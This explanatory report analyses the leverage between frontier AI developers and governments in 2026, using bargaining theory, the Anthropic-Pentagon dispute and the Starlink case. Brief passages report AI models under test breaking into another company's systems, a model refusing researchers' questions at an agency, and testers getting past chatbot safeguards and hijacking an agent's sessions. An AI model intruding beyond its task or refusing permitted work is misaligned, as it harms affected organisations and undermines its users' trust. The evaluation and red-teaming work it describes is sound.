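# Frontier AI developers' leverage over governments, and whether states come to depend on them

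## The developers, the governments and what each wants from the other

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest available capability. Governments use these models for intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations. Some of those governments also regulate the companies, buy from them and decide which foreigners they may serve. Since early 2026, the companies and the US government have openly disputed who sets the terms, and other states have seen a service they rely on suddenly become unavailable and then return.

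### What a frontier model is and who makes one

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief by Harris and Cho for the US Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets. In training, the developer runs data through thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values that determine what it can do. Running the finished model on a user's request is called inference, and each request takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

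The American developers at or near the front are Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT and ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), which many documents still call xAI. Chinese developers in this group include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. In practice, only the United States and China are home governments, meaning they have legal authority over a frontier developer. Most other countries are dependent states, which use models made abroad.

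Frontier AI development is concentrated mostly because of the money and chips it requires. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent as of May 2025. Secret know-how may matter less. A Google memo that leaked in 2023 conceded that the frontier labs had "no moat", which Woodward and Rogoyski take to mean that nothing fundamental stops one lab from overtaking another. A government that falls out with one developer can therefore look for another, but there are few alternatives and nearly all are in the United States or China.

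### Five roles, and what each side wants in them

A government can face a developer as regulator, customer, funder, protector and controller of exports.

As a regulator, a government wants to know what a model can do before the public gets it, and to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Developers mostly want predictable rules and no long wait between finishing a model and selling it. In the United States, this kind of oversight is largely voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, told officials to set up a framework for evaluating frontier models together with industry. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describes it as an obligation on the companies, but Harris and Cho call the framework voluntary, and so does the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord in that title is the one-page White House Accord on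 Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, promising internal controls, a team to check them and outside audits. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's term for artificial intelligence, which President Trump ordered the executive branch to adopt that same day, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

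Congress has its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In covert tests in spring 2026, they got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and, in under 12 hours, obtained information from each that would be useful for an attack, MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the four.

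Governments want the strongest model, for any lawful purpose, with an assurance that it will still work in a crisis. Developers want revenue and official standing, and some also want a say in how the buyer uses the product. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War) signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers. Anthropic insisted on two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a US legal finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts and systems. The case is still in the courts. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked an appeals court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials also want the court to reconsider,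 and they cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model in their filing, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The sums are small for the seller. Anthropic put its annualized revenue in May 2026 at more than $47 billion, so even the full $200 million would be less than half of one percent of a year's revenue.

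Governments matter even less as funders, because frontier developers have raised their capital elsewhere. According to Segal, the US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. By contrast, governments paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, which gave them a say in what that work produced.

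Developers need protection from rival states, which could steal a model's weights and so get the model without paying to train it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that this falls well short of what is needed to defend against China. She thinks the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, which only the government can supply. The government wants tighter security, but the measures Rosen lists (cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what staff can see) would slow the developers' work.

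The home government controls exports and wants to keep strong models away from adversaries, while the developer wants to keep its foreign customers and employees. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred all foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models.

These aims conflict within a single government. The Pentagon punished Anthropic in February for insisting on limits to what Claude may do, and in June the Commerce Department acted because, as Anthropic understood it, someone had found a way around the limits on the company's newest models. A state that depends on foreign developers has fewer roles that could conflict. It can regulate what companies sell on its territory, buy their products and fund local alternatives, but it cannot license the export of a model that belongs to another jurisdiction or guard weights stored abroad.

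### The models, and the ways of getting at them

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to about 50 partners, citing its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Constellation Research explained in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the two are the same model, except that Fable 5 has more safeguards and passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some legal commentary confuses Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, but the June export directive covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while the best-known British test results concern Mythos Preview.

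OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said four weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule this out.

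A government can reach a model in several ways, and they differ most in who can switch it off.

With a public service such as Fable 5, the model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can cut off any or all customers at any moment, and its home government can order it to. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Any foreign ministry using the service lost access along with every other customer.

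A restricted service works the same way but is open only to a few selected customers, often with fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 this way through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The developers used to choose the members. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun to decide which companies get access. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government gives no approvals for private releases. If the two sources are right, either the developer or the administration can keep a company out of a restricted service.

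The third arrangement puts a copy of the model on government computers. Anthropic supplied one under the name ClaudeGov. During the litigation, the US government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found that Anthropic could influence the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe noted in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government can therefore switch off a copy of this kind, but it does not control the behaviour that the model learned in training or the supply of newer versions.

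A state that has a model's weights, and engineers who can retrain it, is free of even the first of those limits. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 under a custom licence, so others can run it on their own machines, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot switch it off remotely, and can do little more than sue over the licence or decline to publish the next model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a state that wants sovereign inference (running a model on computers under national control, whoever trained it) still needs a substantial data centre. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would have the same lasting possession.

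Governments can learn about a model by testing it before release, but testing doesn't give them use of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can end this access at any time, and the government needs the developer's help to test a model's full capability. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran American closed models with safeguards disabled, but they could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Many details of the newer American process are confidential, according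 to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026).

### Why governments treat the models as strategic

A state's strategic capacity is what it needs to defend itself, gather intelligence and keep its economy and infrastructure running. The clearest public evidence that frontier models are now relevant to this capacity comes from AISI's test "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

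AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's May report gave GPT-5.5 3 of 10, too small a difference to be meaningful with ten attempts, and gave the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview 6 of 10. By July, four publicly released closed models had solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

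These numbers are not success rates against a bank or a ministry, and AISI does not present them as such.

The network had no active defenders, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the builders had included a workable attack path. The results still indicate that several commercial models can take over a small, weakly defended network on their own once someone gives them access.

Officials worry as much about how fast AI capabilities are improving as about how capable models already are. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI cannot yet tell whether they are the start of a faster trend.

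The most recent example comes from cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, urged operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited discoveries that frontier labs had disclosed to the government, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. The companies claimed less than that headline suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than scheduled.

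### Main events of 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon seeks use of Claude for any lawful military purpose; Anthropic refuses | Fried |
| 27 February | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Defense Secretary Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation | Harris and Cho |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination under two statutes | Steptoe |
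| 9 March | Anthropic files two lawsuits | Harris and Cho |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks one designation and Trump's order | Harris and Cho |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | AI Security Institute |
| 1 May | By this date the Pentagon has agreed to use models and services from eight companies, without Anthropic, on classified systems | Harris and Cho |
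| 2 June | Trump issues Executive Order 14409 on voluntary evaluation of frontier models | Harris and Cho |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Harris and Cho |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for all customers | Anthropic |
| June | The administration asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Fried |
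| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Harris and Cho |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| July | OpenAI discloses that models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra | OpenAI |
| 27 August | The California judge permanently blocks one designation | Harris and Cho |
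| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit appeals court upholds the other designation | Steptoe |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
| 4 October | Trump announces an interagency Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
| 20 October | Seventeen former officials ask the D.C. Circuit to reconsider | MeriTalk |
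| 18 November | The GAO publishes its covert tests of four AI platforms | MeriTalk |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography | Tangermann |
| 3 December | Officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines of 31 December and 31 January | CNA |

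## What leverage is, and what gives one side more of it

Leverage is the ability to get better terms from another party because it would lose more than you would if there were no agreement. A party's fallback is what it would have without an agreement. The terms between a government and a frontier developer include the price, which uses the developer permits, how early officials may test a model, when the public gets it, and how easily the service can be stopped.

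Other kinds of power can produce the same outcomes as leverage. A developer that convinces a minister that a model is dangerous has influence rather than leverage, because the minister would act the same way if the company had nothing to withhold. Authority is a right to command, so the Commerce Department's June order bound Anthropic whether or not the company had other customers. Market share measures only sales, and a company that sells to most of the market has little leverage if its customers can quickly change supplier. A tiny company has a great deal of leverage if it is the only maker of a part that an air force needs.

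### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power is a property of a relationship rather than of a person or group. "Anthropic is powerful" therefore means little unless we say over whom. A depends on B more the more A wants the things B controls, and less the more easily A can get them elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson defines B's power over A as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and he treats it as equal to A's dependence on B.

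Two parties can have power over each other at the same time. Emerson calls the difference between their power the power advantage, and the average of their dependence the cohesion of the relation. A government and a developer that badly need each other have a lot of power over each other, even if neither can dominate. Power in this sense is only a potential, and it becomes visible when one party demands something the other doesn't want to give, so one party could depend completely on the other for years without a quarrel.

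Emerson describes authority as power that a group has approved and therefore limited. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean orders the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty sides with the professor. American courts play a similar role when they decide which government orders to a developer are lawful.

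Emerson's evidence comes from small groups. His running illustration is children choosing playmates, and the two experiments he cites measured conformity, which rose with members' investment in the group and fell when other groups accepted them. These settings are far from defence procurement, but his account of power and dependence still applies, particularly his list of ways a weaker party can restore the balance. It can become less interested in what the stronger party provides, find other sources, make the stronger party value the relationship more (he mentions prestige, which is easy to give), or join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nobody else to deal with. A state could do all of these with a frontier developer by using fewer frontier models, funding a rival, offering official standing, or buying jointly with other states.

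He separates these from cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until meeting the demand no longer hurts. For example, a ministry might come to regard its supplier's conditions as sensible policy. It would feel better off, but it would depend on the supplier as much as before and be just as exposed to the next demand.

Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to trade between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The economist Barry Eichengreen says economists ignored the book for decades but have now revived its central idea, the "influence effect", which is that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. (This report calls Hirschman's "influence" leverage.) His main case was Nazi Germany, which bought goods from Eastern Europe at above world prices. Generous terms can create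 dependence, though Hirschman denied that they were necessary. An exporter with nowhere else to sell depends on its buyer even at ordinary prices.

Hirschman later criticised his own argument for stopping there. *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) points out that the smaller country has more reason to focus on the relationship, because trade with the large partner dominates its affairs while the large partner has many other concerns. The smaller country may therefore work harder to escape its dependence than the larger one does to preserve it. This is some reason to expect dependent states to look for alternatives to foreign models, though they may not be able to afford them.

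### Lobbying power and structural power

Political scientists distinguish two ways companies get what they want from governments. Companies exercise instrumental power through lobbying, donations and media campaigns. Structural power comes from the state's need for what companies do anyway, such as investing and employing people. For example, a government may drop a tax because it expects the tax to reduce investment, even if no company has asked it to.

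*Structural Power in Latin America*, a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, stresses that structural power depends on what policymakers believe, and that even expert economists may disagree about how a reform would affect investment. Lobbying can therefore add to structural power by making officials worry about a loss they had not expected. A developer's warning that a testing rule would let China take the lead may work this way, whether or not it is accurate.

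Business loses many political fights, which is odd if states depend on it this much. In *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, Culpepper (2015) treats the failure to explain these losses as the main failing of the older literature, and proposes describing structural power as a set of mutual dependencies that favour some companies and some states. Certain states, for example, can play companies off against each other. This account suits AI better than a general claim about "Big Tech", because Washington and a dependent state can choose among the same American developers, but only Washington is those developers' home government.

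Writers on AI have mostly asserted structural power without measuring it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, says that vast parts of the economy now depend on the frontier companies' success. This is the older kind of structural power, in which a government hesitates to hurt a company for fear of causing a crash. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a more direct kind, in which the US government performs core executive functions on private digital systems, and those systems shape what it can know and do. One kind could end while the other continued. If the stock market had already collapsed, the government would no longer fear causing a collapse, but a tax office whose records sit on a company's servers would still need those servers.

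In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) suggest that a state's economic dependence on technology lets AI companies deter strict oversight by threatening to leave. They cite Singapore, where technology made up 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024. But that figure covers the country's whole technology industry, of which AI developers are a small part, and they don't show that any developer made the threat. They are more convincing when they argue that states and companies often strengthen each other. States provide subsidies and companies provide surveillance or military tools, so a gain for one is not automatically a loss for the other.

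*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) adds a third category, discursive power, which concerns ideas and how people talk about an issue. Much of it would count as influence under the definition used here. Keeping it separate from leverage matters because a government can answer a bad argument even if it has no alternative supplier.

Developers could also use their position openly. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Washington would also have some control over such a threat, as the June order showed.

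### The bargaining rule, with numbers

The side that depends less on the other has the advantage. Measuring that advantage requires a rule for how the two sides divide the gains from a deal. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, provides the standard one. It assumes two rational parties and a few general conditions, including that they leave no gain unclaimed and that parties in identical positions get identical results. The only outcome that meets these conditions maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. When the parties can transfer value one for one, as with money, each gets its fallback plus half of what agreement adds.

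Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's use of a model creates value of 100 for a state and a firm together. The state could get 80 from a rival supplier, and the firm could earn 5 by using the same computing capacity for someone else. Without a deal they would have 85 between them, so agreement adds 15. If they split that gain equally, each gets 7.5 more than it would without a deal.

| Situation | State's fallback | Firm's fallback | Agreement adds | State gets | Firm gets |
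|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival suppliers | 80 | 5 | 15 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| One clear leader | 30 | 5 | 65 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| One clear leader; state can impose a loss of 20 | 30 | −15 | 85 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| One clear leader; firm has other buyers waiting | 30 | 25 | 45 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

When one firm pulls clearly ahead, its share triples only because the state's alternative has got worse. The firm's product is worth no more to the state than before. The state still gets the larger share, because its fallback is worth 30 and the firm's is worth 5.

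The state gets 50 plus half the difference between the two fallbacks, so each extra point in its own fallback is worth half a point in the deal. This is why a government might sensibly pay for a second supplier it hardly uses.

It also makes the definition of leverage more exact. Under the terms that the rule produces, both sides would lose the same amount by walking away, which is 32.5 each when there is one clear leader. To see who "would lose more", we have to compare their losses at a neutral starting point, such as an even split. At an even split, the state would lose 20 by leaving and the firm would lose 45, so the state has more leverage. A firm can still have less leverage than its customer after gaining leverage for years.

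A side that can impose a loss gains leverage because the threat lowers the other side's fallback. In the example, threatening a supply chain risk designation moves 10 points to the state, which never has to carry out the threat. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his earlier analysis to threats and assumes that a party must do what it threatened if talks fail. Real governments can back down, and carrying out a threat usually hurts them too. If the state would lose 8 points by carrying out the threat, its own fallback drops to 22 and it gains 6 points instead of 10. If it would lose more than the 20 points it would inflict, it does better without the threat.

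The last row of the table is especially relevant to frontier developers because their government contracts are small next to their other revenue. When computing capacity is scarce, a developer can sell other customers the capacity that one agency turns down. That option raises the firm's fallback to 25 and brings the two sides close to an even split.

### What the numbers leave out

The rule describes a single deal, but governments and developers deal with each other for years. A developer that exploits its leverage over an agency this year gives the agency a reason to train its staff on a competitor's product. A government that punishes a supplier leads other suppliers to ask for protection before they sign. Both effects tend to restrain the stronger party, though the table does not show by how much. Later bargaining models also give the more patient side a larger share, and a firm barely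 affected by losing a contract can wait longer than an agency with a deadline.

A government is also not a single bargainer. One department may want to punish a company whose model another wants to use. Courts can also change the fallbacks during the negotiation. If the firm in the example thinks a judge has an even chance of striking down the penalty, its expected loss from the penalty falls from 20 to 10, and the state gets 67.5 instead of 72.5. The courts split over Anthropic's two designations, so neither side could have put a firm number on the penalty in advance.

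The rule assumes that each side will give up any term for enough in return, but some firms refuse on principle to sell their models for certain uses. If the state wants only such a use, no division of the 100 will produce a deal. Outsiders can't easily tell a principle from a bargaining position. Anthropic went to court and kept its two limits on military use, which is consistent with conviction, but also with expecting to lose more customers and staff by giving in. A government can refuse on principle too, for instance because it thinks no supplier should decide how an army uses what it buys.

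The parties may also misjudge their own positions. A government that cannot test a model properly doesn't know what it would lose by going without it, so a developer could gain from exaggerating its lead. The example also leaves out the public, who might end up with a less safe model under a deal that is good for both the state and the firm.

### Hold-up

A buyer's fallback can get worse after the contract is signed, often because of the buyer's own choices. If the buyer builds its systems around one supplier, it would lose that investment by leaving, so the supplier can ask for terms that are worse for the buyer. Economists call this problem hold-up, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian gave one of the standard accounts of it in 1978.

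In the example, the firm's leverage can grow without any change in the market. Suppose an agency signs while suppliers are competing, so its fallback is 80 and the firm gets 12.5. Over the next two years the agency connects its databases to the firm's model, gets the model approved for secret material and trains thousands of staff on it. Rival models are as good as ever, but switching to one would now cost 50, so the agency's fallback drops to 30. At renewal the firm can get 37.5 for the same service. It might take the gain through a higher price, tighter limits on use or slower delivery of new versions.

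A careful buyer will anticipate becoming dependent on its supplier. It can demand fixed renewal terms, keep a second supplier running or insist on a copy of the model that it can operate itself. It might instead limit how much it relies on the model, which protects it but wastes some of what it paid for. Competing suppliers will also offer low prices to win a customer who will find it hard to leave, which can give the buyer part of the supplier's later gain in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for a nominal $1 in August 2025. These offers fit that pattern, but ordinary software companies also do this to get customers to try a product.

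Contracts solve only part of the problem, because nobody can list every future use of a general-purpose model. The buyer can also reopen the terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A firm that has built a special version of its model for one government would lose that investment if it lost the customer.

How hard it is to switch between frontier models is an empirical question. Most of them take text in and give text out, so replacing one should be far easier than changing the engines of a fighter aircraft. Approvals, connected systems and staff habits are harder to transfer to a new model.

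### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-known recent case of a company controlling something a state at war needed is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for it two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Musk switched it on within hours. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it for communications at the front and for flying drones.

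The most famous decision concerns Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast in September 2022, while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later added that US sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch the service on. Both men agree that he declined the request, but it is less clear whether he was free to grant it.

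Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals lost service and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, the company withdrew a service that troops already relied on, which is much more serious than declining to extend one.

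SpaceX has openly acknowledged a third restriction. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

The definition of leverage distinguishes these cases better than the word "control" does. The drone limits meet the definition. Ukraine wanted unrestricted use but kept the service on SpaceX's terms because it would have lost far more than SpaceX if the relationship had ended. Musk need not have wanted money or advantage, since leverage depends on what a party can get, whatever its motive. The Crimea refusal is a weaker example. SpaceX declined to provide something it had not been providing, and the episode mostly shows that Ukraine could not overcome a refusal. An unannounced shutdown in Kherson would prove how dependent Ukraine was, but without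 a demand it would not be bargaining.

In well under a year, the US government bought a right to Starlink service in Ukraine that had previously depended on Musk's discretion. SpaceX told the Pentagon in a September 2022 letter that it could not fund the service indefinitely. After CNN reported the letter in October, Musk said the company would keep paying anyway. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. According to Isaacson, SpaceX also supplied Starshield, a military service whose use the US government controls.

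Ukraine and its European allies had no such quick remedy. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied it. If the report is accurate, the US government was using SpaceX's position as leverage of its own, and either the government or the company could stop the service. The next month Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and would look for another supplier if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk then promised never to switch it off.

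European governments spent heavily on alternatives to Starlink. Germany paid for Ukraine to use the satellites of the French company Eutelsat, but as of April 2025 this covered fewer than a thousand terminals, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. France then led a financial rescue of Eutelsat and became its largest shareholder. The European Union has ordered its own network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites and full service planned for around 2030. These efforts are examples of the search for other sources that Emerson described, but by early 2026 they had not given Ukraine a fallback comparable to Starlink.

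In the meantime SpaceX and Ukraine drew closer. Russian forces had been using smuggled terminals, some on attack drones. In February 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that only registered terminals would work in Ukraine, and Musk said that steps against unauthorised Russian use had succeeded. The change helped Ukraine a great deal, but like every earlier change it depended on the company's cooperation.

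Starlink had no close competitor, so it is an extreme case of the "one clear leader" row in the table. Frontier developers do have close competitors, so a state should find it easier to replace a model than Ukraine would to replace a satellite network. The case is most useful as evidence about timing, because the alternatives Europe began to fund during the war would arrive years after the disputes that made them urgent.

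### Signs that leverage is moving

The best evidence of leverage is a dispute in which one side gave up something it had wanted to keep, because power shows only when a demand meets resistance. The next best evidence is a change in either side's fallback options, which often comes earlier. Large contracts, lobbying budgets and public quarrels are weak evidence by themselves. For example, a government may buy a lot from a company it could quickly replace.

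Leverage would be passing to developers if:

- An agency renews a contract at a higher price or with fewer permitted uses, while the developer's prices to the public are flat or falling.
- A developer turns down a request that it would once have met, and the government keeps buying.
- A government stops enforcing a rule against one developer after that developer delays or withholds a model. (If officials simply came to agree with the company, that would be influence, or possibly regulatory capture.)
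- Agencies let their second suppliers lapse, or their own estimates of how long a replacement would take get longer each year.
- Officials stop threatening a penalty that they have the legal power to impose, because they need the model.

It would be passing to governments if:

- An agency moves to another developer's model within weeks, and the people using it report no serious loss.
- A developer drops a restriction on use after losing a contract, or after a threat to its other business.
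- New contracts fix the renewal terms and let the government go on running its copy during a dispute.
- An open-weight model passes an agency's own tests for work that it used to buy from a closed developer.
- Several dependent states negotiate as one buyer and get terms that none of them could get alone.
- Developers hold back finished models at officials' request, with no law requiring it and a rival ready to take the sales.

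These signs may differ between countries. The US government could gain leverage over a developer in the same month that a dependent state loses it, especially if the US uses its new leverage to decide which foreigners the developer may serve.

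## Whether governments can judge what the models can do

A government that can't test a model has to rely on the developer's account of it. The evaluation gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its models and what a government can find out for itself. A wide gap weakens the government in a negotiation. The government also has to test rival models to know how good its alternatives are if it doesn't reach a deal.

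Developers don't hold all the relevant knowledge. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding paper for what is now AISI, argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A developer may know how well its model writes attack code without knowing which networks an enemy is trying to enter. Neither side knows some things, such as whether a model behaves the same way in a test as outside one, so closing the gap in knowledge between governments and developers would not be enough to understand the models well.

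### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the model before release, especially if the developer is about to publish the weights, which nobody can recall. It also needs a version without safeguards. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score could reflect those refusals or a lack of ability. Information about training helps the evaluator interpret the scores, for example by showing whether the test questions were in the training data. Finally, the evaluator needs some information about how the developer uses the model internally, because developers run models for weeks or months before anyone else can.

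The evaluator also needs staff who can design hard tests and enough time to run them before the launch, and the developer normally chooses the launch date. A shortage of computing power limits the evaluator mainly when it tests open-weight models, because developers run closed models themselves.

Developers have given British and American testers much of this voluntarily. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with "helpful-only" variants, which don't refuse requests. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also attacked successive versions of the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined ordinary hacking with tricks on the agent itself, and could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts.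 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Developers therefore get expert security work from these arrangements, which gives them a reason to continue even without a law requiring it. They would still lose less than the governments if the arrangements ended, because they can hire other testers.

The American arrangements are voluntary too. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI updated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order asks developers to provide models voluntarily 30 days before a wider release. The review process that the White House discussed with companies in August was to cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

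The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, including details of training methods, data and computing power. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Office suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
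|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About £66 million a year | About $10 million from Congress for 2026 | No separate testing budget; a tender of about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A few dozen, by press estimates | More than 125, spread over policy, research and enforcement |
| Power to demand a test | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market |
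| Model before release | By consent | By consent | No general right |
| Version without safeguards | By consent | By consent | The Act does not mention it |
| Training information | By consent | By consent | By law |
| Sight of internal use | By consent | By consent | Limited |
| Fines | None | None | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

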